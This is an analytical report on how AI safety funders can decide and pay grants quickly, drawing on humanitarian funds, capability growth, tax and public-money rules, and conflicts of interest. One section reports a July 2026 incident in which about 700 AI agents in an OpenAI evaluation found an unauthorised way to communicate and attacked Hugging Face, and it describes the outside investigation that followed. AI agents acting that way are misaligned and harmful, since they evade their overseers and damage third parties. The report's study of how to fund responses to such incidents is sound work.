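Start Network, an association of aid agencies, has run the Start Fund since 2014 for small and medium-sized crises that attract little publicity or money. Its backers include the British, Irish, Dutch and Belgian governments and the European Commission. According to The Commonwealth's *Start Fund*, these backers have delegated their authority, so the aid agencies manage the fund themselves.

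When someone raises an alert, Start Network first decides whether to allocate money to the crisis and then which projects to support. Acted's *Start Fund* says that local committees of staff from member agencies and their partners choose the projects within 72 hours of the alert. Start Network's *SF & DRC Hub Protocol* (2024) says that the whole cycle is usually complete within that time. Both descriptions come from organisations that belong to the system or run it. The 72 hours cover only the time taken to choose projects, so people affected by the crisis may wait longer for help.

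Committee members know which agencies have people on the ground, but they may also be judging their competitors, or agencies that will soon judge them. Donors who delegate to such a committee trust it to handle these conflicts of interest within three days.

The committees can move so quickly partly because Start Network vets its members beforehand. It also sorts them into tiers, which affect what they can apply for. Tier 1 members had no access to the Start Fund until June 2026, when a pilot opened it to eligible members in India, Pakistan, South Sudan, Somalia and Guatemala (Start Network, *Tier 1 Pilot Launches to Expand Funding Access*, 2026). The pilot also gives them training and support, and runs until December 2027.

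Checking organisations in advance can let a fund pay those on its list quickly but shut out everyone else, and local groups are the most likely to be left off the list. A report cited in Start Network's *Ukraine Local Pooled Fund* (2024) found that less than 1% of humanitarian contributions in Ukraine went directly to Ukrainian organisations. The proposed remedy was a new fund that would check some applicants less strictly than others.

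Members still have to account for what they do. Start Network's *Manual del Start Fund* (2023), the fund's handbook in Spanish, has chapters on project reports and on reporting incidents such as fraud, data breaches or money reaching terrorists. Most of this work comes after the grant, so it doesn't delay the release of money.

### A common design

These quick decisions had four things in common. The money was already in an account. The funder knew, or could safely assume, that the recipient was a real organisation able to receive the money. Someone had the authority to say yes, and most of the paperwork came later. Fast Grants asked its grantees for little more than public drafts of their papers and a paragraph each month.

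Four cases can't prove that this design causes speed, but the exceptions provide some evidence. Fast Grants stopped when its account ran low. The World Bank's insurance had money ready and recipients it knew well, but an elaborate trigger still delayed payment for weeks. In AI safety, Lightspeed Grants made a 60-day promise but relied on the S-process. A commenter on *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?* recalls that decisions took much longer than expected and suspects that one small delay can stall the whole process.

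Checking organisations in advance is probably the easiest practice for AI safety funders to copy, and they could share the results. The Scottish Government's *Small Grants Fund* did something similar from late March 2020, when it offered quick grants to community groups that had recently passed due diligence. The drawback is that some checks go unused. If a check costs $1,000 and one organisation in five needs urgent money before the check expires, checking costs $5,000 per urgent grant. That is 1% of a $500,000 grant but more than the full value of a $3,000 one, so a list of approved organisations makes sense for research groups but much less for individual students.

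### Where the comparison fails

People may disagree about how bad a flood or an epidemic will get, but they can count the flooded houses or the cases. AI safety has no count that everyone accepts as a sign of danger, and measures of AI capability are at best a rough substitute. But some AI emergencies are easy to see, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Funding an outside investigation of such an emergency is much closer to disaster relief than most AI safety research is.

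Relief agencies also know how to use the money, because they have delivered water and shelter many times and can often expand by buying more supplies. Fast Grants paid scientists who already had laboratories and were working on the virus. An AI safety group that receives $1 million may need six months to find two suitable researchers, so a decision in 48 hours instead of two weeks would barely change when their work begins. A fast decision matters far more to a group that already has its staff but has no money for next month's salaries, or for computing time on a study that is ready to run.

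Fast Grants could review applications quickly partly because of who applied. Its reviewers could judge a virologist with a laboratory and a publication record in a few minutes. A large share of the grants went to the top twenty institutions, although the founders had expected to find their best opportunities elsewhere. Many AI safety applicants are new to research. A reviewer who gave them four to eight minutes each would rely on famous names and personal recommendations, and would probably miss the unusual projects that a separate fast fund could be good at finding.

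Checking grants after the money is spent is also less of a safeguard in AI safety research. Scientists can compare a saliva test with a nasal swab and learn within weeks whether it works. A method for detecting deception in today's AI models may perform well in a paper and fail on the next generation of models, and experts may disagree about whether it was ever useful. An auditor can confirm that the grantee spent the money on research, but not whether the research made AI safer. A fast fund might therefore repeat its mistakes for years without recognizing them.

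Finally, emergency work is hard to keep up. The British experts met weekly for a few months and enjoyed the camaraderie, but some fatigue and dissatisfaction still set in. Fast Grants needed only 20 to 40 hours from each reviewer and spent its money in less than two years. AI development has no comparable end date, so a permanent fast fund would need paid staff and regular new money, as CERF has. It couldn't count on busy scientists to set aside their other work for a week.

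## Can funding keep up when AI capabilities change within months?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours has a 50% time horizon of four hours. The model itself may need only minutes, since the four hours are the person's working time, used as a measure of difficulty.

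The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) later estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

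The newest growth is the hardest to measure. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in spring 2026 it could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. A correction METR made in March also lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

### Growth during a decision

If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a wait of t days. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, during a five-month wait.

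Some of the largest grants have taken much less time. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

| Wait | Example | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
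|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | BlueDot rapid grants | 1.03 times | 1.04 times |
| 12 days | Tsimerman's institute | 1.07 times | 1.10 times |
| 6 weeks | Resolution | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 months | Roughly the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |

People announce their quickest grants, so the typical wait at Coefficient is probably longer. But a typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

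The growth figures show how out of date a proposal may become, but not how much the delay reduces safety. Suppose an applicant proposes to test AI agents on tasks that take a person four hours, because that is about the limit of current models. Five months later, the limit is around nine and a half hours and the test is too easy. If the applicant can design harder tasks in two weeks, the delay has added two weeks of work. A mathematical theory or a training course would hardly become outdated in that time.

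Some research gets easier with delay. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical questions in alignment. Two years ago, a team would have needed more people to get the same results.

A long study goes out of date even when the funding decision is quick. If the research takes a year, the horizon grows about 19-fold between application and results with a five-month decision, and still about eightfold with a five-day one. Funders can help at lower cost by letting grantees change the models and tasks they study without applying again.

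### When the decision is the bottleneck

How much a faster funding decision helps depends on how long the rest of the project takes. Suppose a new group waits five months for money, then needs four months to hire and eight to do the research. A five-day decision would shorten the total from 17 months to about 12. If an existing team only needs money for a one-month experiment, the same change would shorten the total from six months to a little over one.

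Hiring limits many of the larger projects. Barnes, who leads METR, says the main constraint on its work is finding excellent researchers and engineers. She adds that fundraising limits recruiting to some degree, because METR competes with very high pay at AI companies. A larger grant can therefore speed up hiring, but a faster grant speeds it up only if METR is waiting for the money before making offers.

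Even organisations that hire quickly grow more slowly than AI models' time horizon. Kairos, which helps people enter the field of AI safety, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. It doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six, which would give it four times as many staff after a year. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it becomes eight times longer in a year. Studying a model with eight times the horizon doesn't require eight times as many staff. But new staff need training and managers need time to learn, and more money doesn't speed up either very much.

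Waiting for access to models can delay a project that has both staff and money. Suppose a company takes six months to give researchers access to a model. If the researchers can negotiate access while a funder considers their application, cutting the funder's decision from five months to five days won't let the project start any sooner. Faster funding does help if the company won't negotiate until the researchers have funding, because a five-month decision would then bring the total wait to 11 months.

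The speed of a funding decision matters most when the work has a fixed deadline. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office needed these tests before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. A five-month decision would have taken up nearly all the available time.

### Who paid for the response to the Hugging Face breach?

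The July 2026 breach is a good test of whether AI safety funders can respond to an emergency. AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July and added on 29 July that it was working with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared on 26 August, 28 days after the outside investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). In those 28 days, an application to a five-month grant round would have gone less than a fifth of the way to a decision.

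Both organisations already had funding. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced backing from a collaborative funding initiative almost two years before the breach. METR also lists support from Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Astralis Foundation, and pooled funds run by Longview and the German organisation Effektiv Spenden, as well as funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list is undated, so some of this support may have come after July. METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free model access, which it uses.

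Redwood received its $36 million from Coefficient. METR doesn't list Coefficient among its donors, so the two groups seem to have had fairly separate backers.

There is no public sign that a new grant paid for the investigation. In September, Coefficient wrote that its staff had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. It didn't say when it approved the grant, so the discussions may have started before the breach. Still, the money was meant to help Redwood expand its work, and Redwood hardly needed it to send one person to OpenAI.

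The investigation was also cheap. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Assuming each of them cost $400,000 a year, four weeks of work from each came to about $92,000 in total, not counting help from colleagues. They analysed the records with one of OpenAI's models, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free.

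The free credits are a weakness in an independent investigation, and an emergency grant could have replaced them. But it couldn't have fixed the more serious limits. The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents they studied or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had planned two days on site and stayed for six only because OpenAI invited them back twice.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour if the investigation is to be full. Only the AI company can grant this access, though a government could require it to.

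A few people also seem to have supplied much of the expertise. Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as a Redwood employee contracting with METR, and by November METR's staff page listed him. It isn't clear whether he has left Redwood. Funding two organisations to respond to emergencies doesn't double the field's capacity if they rely on the same experts.

In this investigation, the funding that mattered let specialists put their other work aside. A grant approved in August would probably have come too late to train anyone else. One investigation isn't enough to settle how funders should prepare.

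### Four ways to be ready

Funders can arrange in advance for money or people to be available when something changes. These are the main options.

| Arrangement | What happens in advance | Wait when the need arises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core funding | A group hires staff who can change tasks | None, if it has the right people | It may not have the right people |
| Reserves | A group or funder saves money | Almost none, if the group holds it | Other funders may give less |
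| Conditional instalments | A funder promises more if the group meets set conditions | The time needed to check them | The conditions may reward the wrong thing |
| Capability trigger | A funder promises money if AI reaches a set level | The time needed to measure and pay | The measurement may be late or wrong |

Core funding worked well in July because investigators didn't have to justify a new project to a funder. Core funding also wastes little, since the staff do ordinary research between emergencies. But a group with core funding may still have promised results to other donors. A funder could state in each grant that staff may spend, say, six weeks a year on emergencies without asking permission.

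Founders Pledge has funded a cheaper way to prepare by giving Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, $301,600 to run standing groups in which about 130 organisations share information and plan together, or about $2,300 per organisation. When Claude Mythos came out, dozens of organisations had each tried to work out a response alone, and some of their public statements contradicted one another. The standing groups haven't yet faced another major release, so it is too early to know how much duplication they prevent.

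Reserves are more useful when a group loses a funder. A group that spends $500,000 a month needs about $2.7 million to last through a funding decision that takes 161 days. But a funder who sees that money in the bank may subtract it from the next grant, a form of funding displacement. The group then has no reason to save. Funders who want grantees to hold reserves should agree on an amount to ignore when deciding how much to give.

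A shared reserve takes less money than separate ones. Suppose each of ten organisations has a one-in-ten chance of needing an extra $1 million this year. Separate reserves would tie up $10 million, while a shared reserve of $3 million would cover all the needs about 99% of the time if they are independent. This works for emergencies that affect one or two organisations, but all ten might lose donors in the same month if AI shares crash, so each still needs some savings of its own.

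Conditional instalments are best suited to planned growth. In by far the largest example, Coefficient promised Resolution (formerly Sequent) $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution is building teams of theorists and engineers under Geoffrey Irving. It wants to pay well above normal nonprofit salaries and buy a lot of computing power, though not enough for large training runs.

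The split protects Coefficient if Resolution can't find enough good people. It also helps Resolution plan, because its leaders know roughly what they have to do to get the rest of the money. If Coefficient had given $108 million and invited another application later, Resolution might have had to hire more cautiously.

Resolution's announcement doesn't give the hiring target or say who decides whether Resolution has met the conditions. A target based only on headcount would reward hiring quickly over hiring well. Tying part of the money to computing needs seems sensible, since nobody can predict how much computing a research group will want in two years. Resolution still has only one funder, though it plans to seek others once it has results.

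Capability triggers tie funding directly to AI progress. For example, a donor might promise $20 million to a list of approved groups once the 50% time horizon reaches 40 hours. This design appears to be untried in AI safety, and the time horizon would be a poor first measure because 40 hours is far above the level that METR can measure reliably. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% error in measuring it moves the payment date by more than a month, and an error by a factor of two moves it by four months.

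METR could also face a conflict of interest if its measurement released money to METR or to groups its staff know well. A growth test can delay money that is ready to be paid out, as it did with the World Bank's pandemic insurance. A simpler trigger would be an event that everyone can recognise, such as an AI company confirming that its agents had broken into another organisation's systems. The donor could then release a small sum at once for an outside investigation and decide on the rest later.

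### A model of when to spend

These arrangements leave open how much money funders should spend this year and how much they should save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a formal model of this choice. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The model treats AI safety funders as one decision-maker whose savings earn interest. Funders can spend on research or on influence over how AI develops, and both accumulate over time with diminishing returns. AGI arrives at an uncertain date, and the research and influence accumulated by then affect the chance that it goes well.

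Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They thought the field was then spending at most 3%.

A two-year version shows why the expected date of AGI matters so much. Suppose a funder has a budget B, spends x this year and saves the rest at a return r. The value of each year's spending is its square root, so four times as much money does twice as much good. There is also a probability q that AGI arrives before next year's money can help. The funder wants the largest possible value of

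√x + (1 − q)√((1 + r)(B − x)).

The best share to spend this year is 1/(1 + (1 − q)²(1 + r)). With a 10% return (r) and no chance of early AGI (q), the funder should spend 48% now. If q is 20%, the share rises to 59%, and if q is 50%, it rises to 78%. These shares are much higher than Cook and Corlouer's because the example stops after two years, but in both cases a funder who thinks AGI may come soon should spend more now, even if its savings would earn a good return.

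The risk of an AI crash has a smaller effect on the best share to spend now. If the funder in the example faces a 10% chance of losing 80% of its savings instead of earning the return, and q is 20%, that share rises only from 59% to about 62%. A funder who can sell AI shares and hold safer investments can avoid much of this risk without making any grants.

A crash might also change how useful saved money is. One comment on Chen's draft suggests that a crash would make rapidly self-improving AI less likely in the near future, which would give safety researchers more time. Others point out that a slump in AI could hurt the whole economy, and other donors would presumably give less. Saved money would be less urgent if researchers had more time but more valuable to grantees if other donors gave less, so it isn't obvious that a funder should save extra for a crash.

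### Spending now or holding back

Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, compared with $168 million in 2024. In its post, unlike in Manifund's table, the $1 billion appears to cover only AI safety. If the sums are comparable, Coefficient's commitments have doubled about every nine months. That is very fast for a foundation, but less than half as fast as the time horizon has grown.

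Coefficient's best argument for this is that organisations need time to hire, plan and expand. If large new donors arrive in 2028, they will need capable groups to fund, and groups first funded that year won't have the two years of experience that earlier funding would have allowed. People who think only about investment returns can easily miss this.

Small early grants can also lead to much larger projects. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund chose this example from its successes while raising money for more such grants, so it is weak evidence about the average early grant. But a later donor with $160 million might have had fewer researchers to fund without a group like Timaeus.

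The main practical argument for holding back is that staff time, not just money, is now scarce. Coefficient says staff time is now what most limits its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for its AI teams, predicts that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. At 1,800 working hours a year, that grantmaker would have about one hour for every $17,000, or one hour for every $56,000 if they moved $100 million.

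Cook and Corlouer's model doesn't account for whether a foundation can recruit enough good grantmakers this year. If it can't, its last dollars may go to weak projects, and it would do better to save that money until someone can assess the options. If the foundation trusts the judgement of direct grantors or a pooled fund, giving them part of the budget seems better than waiting, because they can assess projects now.

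Spending now also creates costs later. Kairos's $50 million is $25 million a year, and Kairos will probably need more than that after the grant ends if it doubles its staff again. Other grantees that have expanded will need renewals too, and new donors with money from AI company shares can't pay for all of them. METR, for instance, won't accept donations that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct.

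Multi-year grants reduce this problem, because a group can hire now if it has been promised money for later. Coefficient gave Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years, more than twice what it gave Epoch over the previous four. A foundation with $100 million could promise its grantees $50 million a year for two years. The grantees would spend more slowly than if the foundation gave everything away this year, but they could start hiring just as soon and would be much less likely to dismiss people next year.

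## To whom do funders answer, and how does that shape a shared fund?

Every funder answers to somebody, even if only to a tax authority, and this affects whom it can pay, how quickly it can pay them and which projects it avoids. A foundation can promise its grantees two years of money because few people can overrule it, while a government agency that makes the same promise depends on next year's budget and on whoever holds office by then. When funders pool their money, the shared fund may be subject to the limits of each.

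The last column of the table is a judgement, since funders rarely say what worries them.

| Funder | Who can call it to account | What it must do before paying | What it fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government department | Parliament and the National Audit Office | Justify the grant, usually hold a competition, sign an agreement | Defending a bad grant in public |
| US federal agency | Congress, the White House, inspectors general | Publish a call, review proposals, get senior approval | Political attack |
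| Company | Shareholders | Whatever its managers require | Helping a competitor or embarrassing itself |
| US private foundation | The tax authority and state attorneys general | Check the recipient's status, with extra steps for individuals and non-charities | Tax penalties |
| Donor-advised fund | The charity that holds the account | Have that charity confirm that the recipient qualifies | A payment the law penalises |
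| Individual donor | Almost nobody | Obey tax and sanctions law | Bad publicity, or being cheated |
| Fund raised from the public | Charity regulators and many small donors | Keep to its stated purpose | Donors leaving |

### Governments

In Britain, the Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, makes one senior official in each department personally answerable to Parliament for the department's spending. That official must be satisfied that a grant is lawful, proper, feasible and good value. If a minister insists on a grant that doesn't meet these standards, the official asks for a written instruction, which normally becomes public. The National Audit Office examines the accounts, and a committee of MPs can summon the official to explain a failure.

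Officials in this position get the blame if an unusual grant fails but little credit if it succeeds. The rulebook discourages departments from paying before a recipient needs the money, which probably explains why the Alignment Project pays in arrears. Novel or contentious spending may also need the Treasury's consent.

AI Forge, an American example, funds research on understanding and controlling AI systems. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, runs it with the National Science Foundation (NSF). Awards are about $1.5 million for one year, Manifund reports, and only American universities can apply. Members of Congress are unlikely to complain about that rule, but it prevents nonprofits such as Redwood Research from leading a proposal, however good their researchers are.

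American agencies answer to both Congress and the president, who may want different things. In August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to have senior political appointees, or people they designate, review and approve grants. Agencies can still ask scientists to assess proposals, but the assessments are only advisory, according to AIP's *Trump gives grantmaking authority to political appointees*. The White House budget office proposed wider rule changes in 2026. Chidi (2026) reported that the proposal drew more than 3,000 public comments within days, almost all opposed. In one, a chemist complained that officials could end a grant at any time and for any reason.

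NSF had already cancelled more than 400 awards by April 2025, after months of scrutiny that included a report from Senator Ted Cruz (Zimmer and Miller, 2025). Democrats have since criticized the agency too. In *Democratic Members Slam NSF for Covert Blacklisting of Universities* (2026), House Science Committee Democrats asked why it had put future awards to Duke, Harvard, Yale and Princeton on hold. In a letter, members of Congress objected to NSF's draft grant rules as a threat to scientific integrity (Tonko, 2026). In *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026), biomedical societies supported the draft's aim of reducing paperwork but warned that parts of it could add to it.

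AI research may be at less risk for now. Four government employees told Scientific American (2026) that NSF funding had largely stalled except in apparently favoured fields, including AI. That is good news for AI Forge's applicants, but the next official may not share that preference, so a partner in a joint fund can't rely on it for a five-year programme.

Annual budgets also put pressure on public funders, whose grants can be slow for months and then rushed. A 43-day government shutdown left NSF with a large backlog of unreviewed proposals, but NSF (2025) still told its staff to commit as much of the year's money as possible by 30 September 2026.

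### Companies

A company that gives money away has to be able to justify it to shareholders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) explains the economist Milton Friedman's argument that profits belong to shareholders, so managers who donate them are giving away other people's property. American courts allow directors a lot of freedom over modest gifts, and shareholders seldom sue. Still, managers can defend a gift more easily if it also helps the business, or at least doesn't help a rival.

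Mercor's $5 million safety fund follows this pattern. The company sells the work of human experts to AI developers, who use it to train and test models. Universities, nonprofits, public benefit corporations and small startups can receive awards, but startups that sell AI training data, which would compete with Mercor, can't. The exclusion makes sense for shareholders, but people who produce training data may know a lot about how training goes wrong.

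Awards can also include the time of experts on Mercor's platform, which makes them cost the company less than their stated value. If $40,000 of a $100,000 award is expert time on which Mercor usually earns a 30% margin, the award costs the company $88,000.

### Foundations and private donors

American law treats a charity that gets its money from one or a few sources as a private foundation, which must pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year. The foundation can't do business with its founders, its managers or their families, even on terms that favor the foundation. If the founder's daughter rents it an office at half the market price, the deal still breaks the rule, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can impose heavy taxes on the people involved.

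A foundation can make grants to companies and other non-charities, but for these grants it must investigate the recipient, get a signed agreement that restricts the money to charitable purposes, collect reports and tell the IRS about the grant. If it wants to pay individuals for study or research, it usually needs the IRS to approve its selection procedure first. It needs this approval only once, not for each grant, and it can go ahead if the IRS doesn't object within 45 days.

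None of these rules covers the quality of the grants, for which a foundation's staff answer to the donor. When Good Ventures narrowed the causes it would support in 2024, Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) had to accept the decision and apologised to the affected grantees.

Donor-advised funds face no annual payout rule, and outsiders can see what grants the charity holding the accounts made but not which donor recommended them. The law is stricter than it is for foundations in one respect, because it penalises any payment from such an account to an individual. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) pays most of its speculation grants from one of these accounts, which is probably one reason it has relied so much on charities as hosts. An older form, SFF's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, required applicants to be charities or to have one as a host. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process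 Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names a receiving charity for each grant, such as an association called Epistea for the AI Futures Project's $505,000. The organisers also set up a sister organisation for smaller grants to individuals, according to EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing*.

People who spend their own money have the most freedom. They can change a budget at short notice if the applicants are better than expected, and Jaan Tallinn has often done so. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $21 million for the first half of 2023, against an estimate of $10 million, and $19.86 million for the main 2024 round, against an estimate of $5–15 million. In 2024 SFF also created a committee that makes grants without applications. A British official who doubled a programme's budget in this way, or made grants without a competition, would have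 to justify the decision.

Funds that raise money from the public answer to thousands of people who each have little reason to check how it is spent. Evaluators can partly make up for this. EA Funds has agreed to let Giving What We Can evaluate its Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once the fund has made enough grants to judge.

### One researcher abroad, three sets of rules

Suppose a researcher in Brazil with no university post needs $50,000 for six months of work on detecting deception in AI models. An American private foundation, a donor-advised fund and AI Forge would all like to support her.

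| | AI Forge | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it pay her directly? | No | Yes, with an approved procedure | No |
| What has to happen first? | An American university has to lead the project and win an award | The foundation selects her under that procedure, checks her identity and agrees on reports | A charity agrees to host the project and take responsibility for the money |
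| Likely delay after a yes | Months, if it is possible at all | Days, or about 45 more if the procedure is new | As long as the host's own checks take |
| Extra cost | The university's overheads | Staff time | The host's fee |

If the host keeps 7%, the donor-advised fund has to give about $53,800 for her to receive $50,000. A wealthy individual could send her the $50,000 the next day, but wouldn't get a tax deduction.

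If the three funders put their money in one account and applied all their rules to every grant, none of it could reach her. If they keep separate shares, the foundation can pay her the whole $50,000, and the donor-advised fund can cover $50,000 of something else the foundation would have funded, such as a university project they both like. She gets her money without a host, and each funder spends as much as it would have if they had split her grant.

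### Combining the rules

The same idea works on a larger scale. Suppose a government agency, a foundation and a private donor each contribute $10 million to a programme, and 100 equally good projects need $300,000 each. The agency can pay only universities. The foundation will pay universities and other charities but doesn't want the extra work of funding anyone else. The private donor will pay anybody. If they keep separate shares and use the most restricted money first, they can fund all 100 projects.

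| Projects | Total cost | Agency pays | Foundation pays | Private donor pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at universities | $15m | $10m | $5m | $0 |
| 20 at other charities | $6m | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| 30 by companies and individuals | $9m | $0 | $0 | $9m |

A shared fund that followed the agency's rule could pay for only the 50 university projects. The other $15 million would go unspent or go to weaker university proposals.

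Separate shares help much less if the funders also insist on splitting every bill equally. Each would pay $5 million towards the university projects, and the foundation and the donor would each pay $3 million for the charities. The donor would then have $2 million left, enough for only six of the remaining 30 projects. The other 24 good projects would get nothing, while the agency and the foundation held about $7 million that they couldn't or didn't want to spend.

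A pool can sometimes loosen the rules instead. If a private foundation gives to a public charity and leaves the choice of recipients entirely to the charity, the charity can fund individuals under its own, lighter rules. This arrangement works well for a fund whose managers choose the grants, such as the Transformative AI Fund. It works less well when funders approve each grant, so a foundation may have to choose between lighter rules and more control. American federal money leaves less room for this because many of its conditions also apply to whoever receives the money next.

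Separate shares also can't protect a grantee from a condition that covers everything it does. In 2025 the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python programming language, withdrew a $1.5 million proposal to NSF for security work. To receive the grant, it would have had to promise not to run programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion "in violation of Federal anti-discrimination laws" (Python Software Foundation, *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal to US government grant program*, 2025). The promise would have covered all its activities, not just the security work, and NSF could have demanded its money back after a breach. Willison (2025), a board member, says the vote to refuse was unanimous but tough, and that a demand for money already spent could have endangered the whole organisation.

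The condition would also have applied to projects funded by the nonprofit's other donors, who had never agreed to it. Before joining a shared programme, funders should therefore find out which members' terms apply to a grantee's whole organisation.

### Keeping AI companies at a distance

A fund that pays people to examine AI companies has a conflict of interest if it also depends on those companies for money, even indirectly through a donor's shares in them. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

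The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. This rule is simple to explain and fairly easy to check, but it is expensive because it rules out the shares that Anthropic's employees have pledged to charity. As Manifund describes it, the rule doesn't mention outside investors in AI companies, who may have just as much to lose from strict regulation as an engineer with shares. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, nearly any wealthy donor might own some, so a rule that covered every shareholder would be hard to apply. Excluding only donors with large holdings would be more practical.

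Coefficient Giving invests in AI and biosecurity companies as well as making grants, which could give its policy grantmakers a stake in companies that new rules would affect. In an October 2026 post, it said that by default it and Good Ventures will give the shares from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. This leaves the grantmakers with no such stake. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the eventual value of the shares is unknown.

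This safeguard is clever but incomplete. Coefficient already gave to the Against Malaria Foundation before this arrangement. If the shares do well, Coefficient could displace its own funding by later giving the charity less cash, and Good Ventures would then benefit from the rise in the shares' value. Coefficient could prevent this by promising to ignore the shares when deciding its cash grants for nets. The arrangement also doesn't cover any AI shares that Dustin Moskovitz owns personally, or remove the natural wish to see a company one has backed succeed.

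Tallinn is more open to questions about conflicts of interest. Shapira (2026), in *Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes him as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Shapira, who was an evaluator in SFF's 2026 round, finds it ironic that wealth from Anthropic is paying for work to reduce the risk of extinction. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on training AI models and a global off switch, either of which could cost Anthropic a lot of money. That is decent evidence that he isn't using his grants to protect his investment, but it doesn't show whether a project aimed at Anthropic in particular would get a fair hearing.

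Selection panels like the Alignment Project's can also keep company donors out of individual grant decisions, at least until the fund needs those companies' money again. A company that wants an independent panel could pay several years in advance, agree not to see the shortlist, and learn who won when everybody else does.

Grantees can protect themselves by finding more donors, and SFF's matching pledges are partly meant to encourage this, according to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. If SFF matches at two to one, a group that raises $50,000 elsewhere gets another $100,000 from SFF. The group still depends on SFF for two thirds of that money, but it has also found other donors.

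### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation raises the same questions on a much larger scale. This nonprofit owned about 26% of OpenAI when the company reorganised in October 2025, and it appoints the company's board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the reorganisation and can hold the foundation to its charitable purpose. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the team that makes the foundation's AI safety grants.

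In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety as well as defences against biological and cyber attacks. It promised to share the grants publicly soon, but according to Manifund it had published no list by 1 November. In late September, Inside Philanthropy reported seven commitments worth $815 million across all the foundation's programmes, over $750 million in approved grant agreements and nearly $200 million paid out. Those figures don't show who received money for safety research or what they agreed to do with it.

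The delay may have innocent causes. The foundation has named only three people on its resilience team, and new grant agreements can take months. But the law doesn't require an early answer. If the foundation uses the calendar year and takes the longest extension, its 2026 tax return isn't due until November 2027.

The delay matters because the foundation owns part of OpenAI. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the reorganisation, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $1.3 billion, ten times the safety grants it was finalising in June. A researcher who finds a serious fault in an OpenAI model could therefore cost the foundation far more than the grant that paid for the research. Although this doesn't mean that anyone there would punish such a researcher, the foundation should disclose more than an ordinary donor, starting with its grantees' names and whether the people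 who chose them own OpenAI shares.

A pooled fund that wanted the foundation's money could ask for it in one irrevocable payment and give the foundation no role in choosing grants. It could also cap the foundation's share at, say, 20%, so that the fund could continue if the foundation left.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's difficult year

Hardly any law governs which projects the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supports, but concern for its reputation affected its grants in 2026. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs SFF's programmes, takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to arrange. It can decline to arrange a grant, most likely when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, according to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Lightcone Commons' funders have no such veto over one another.

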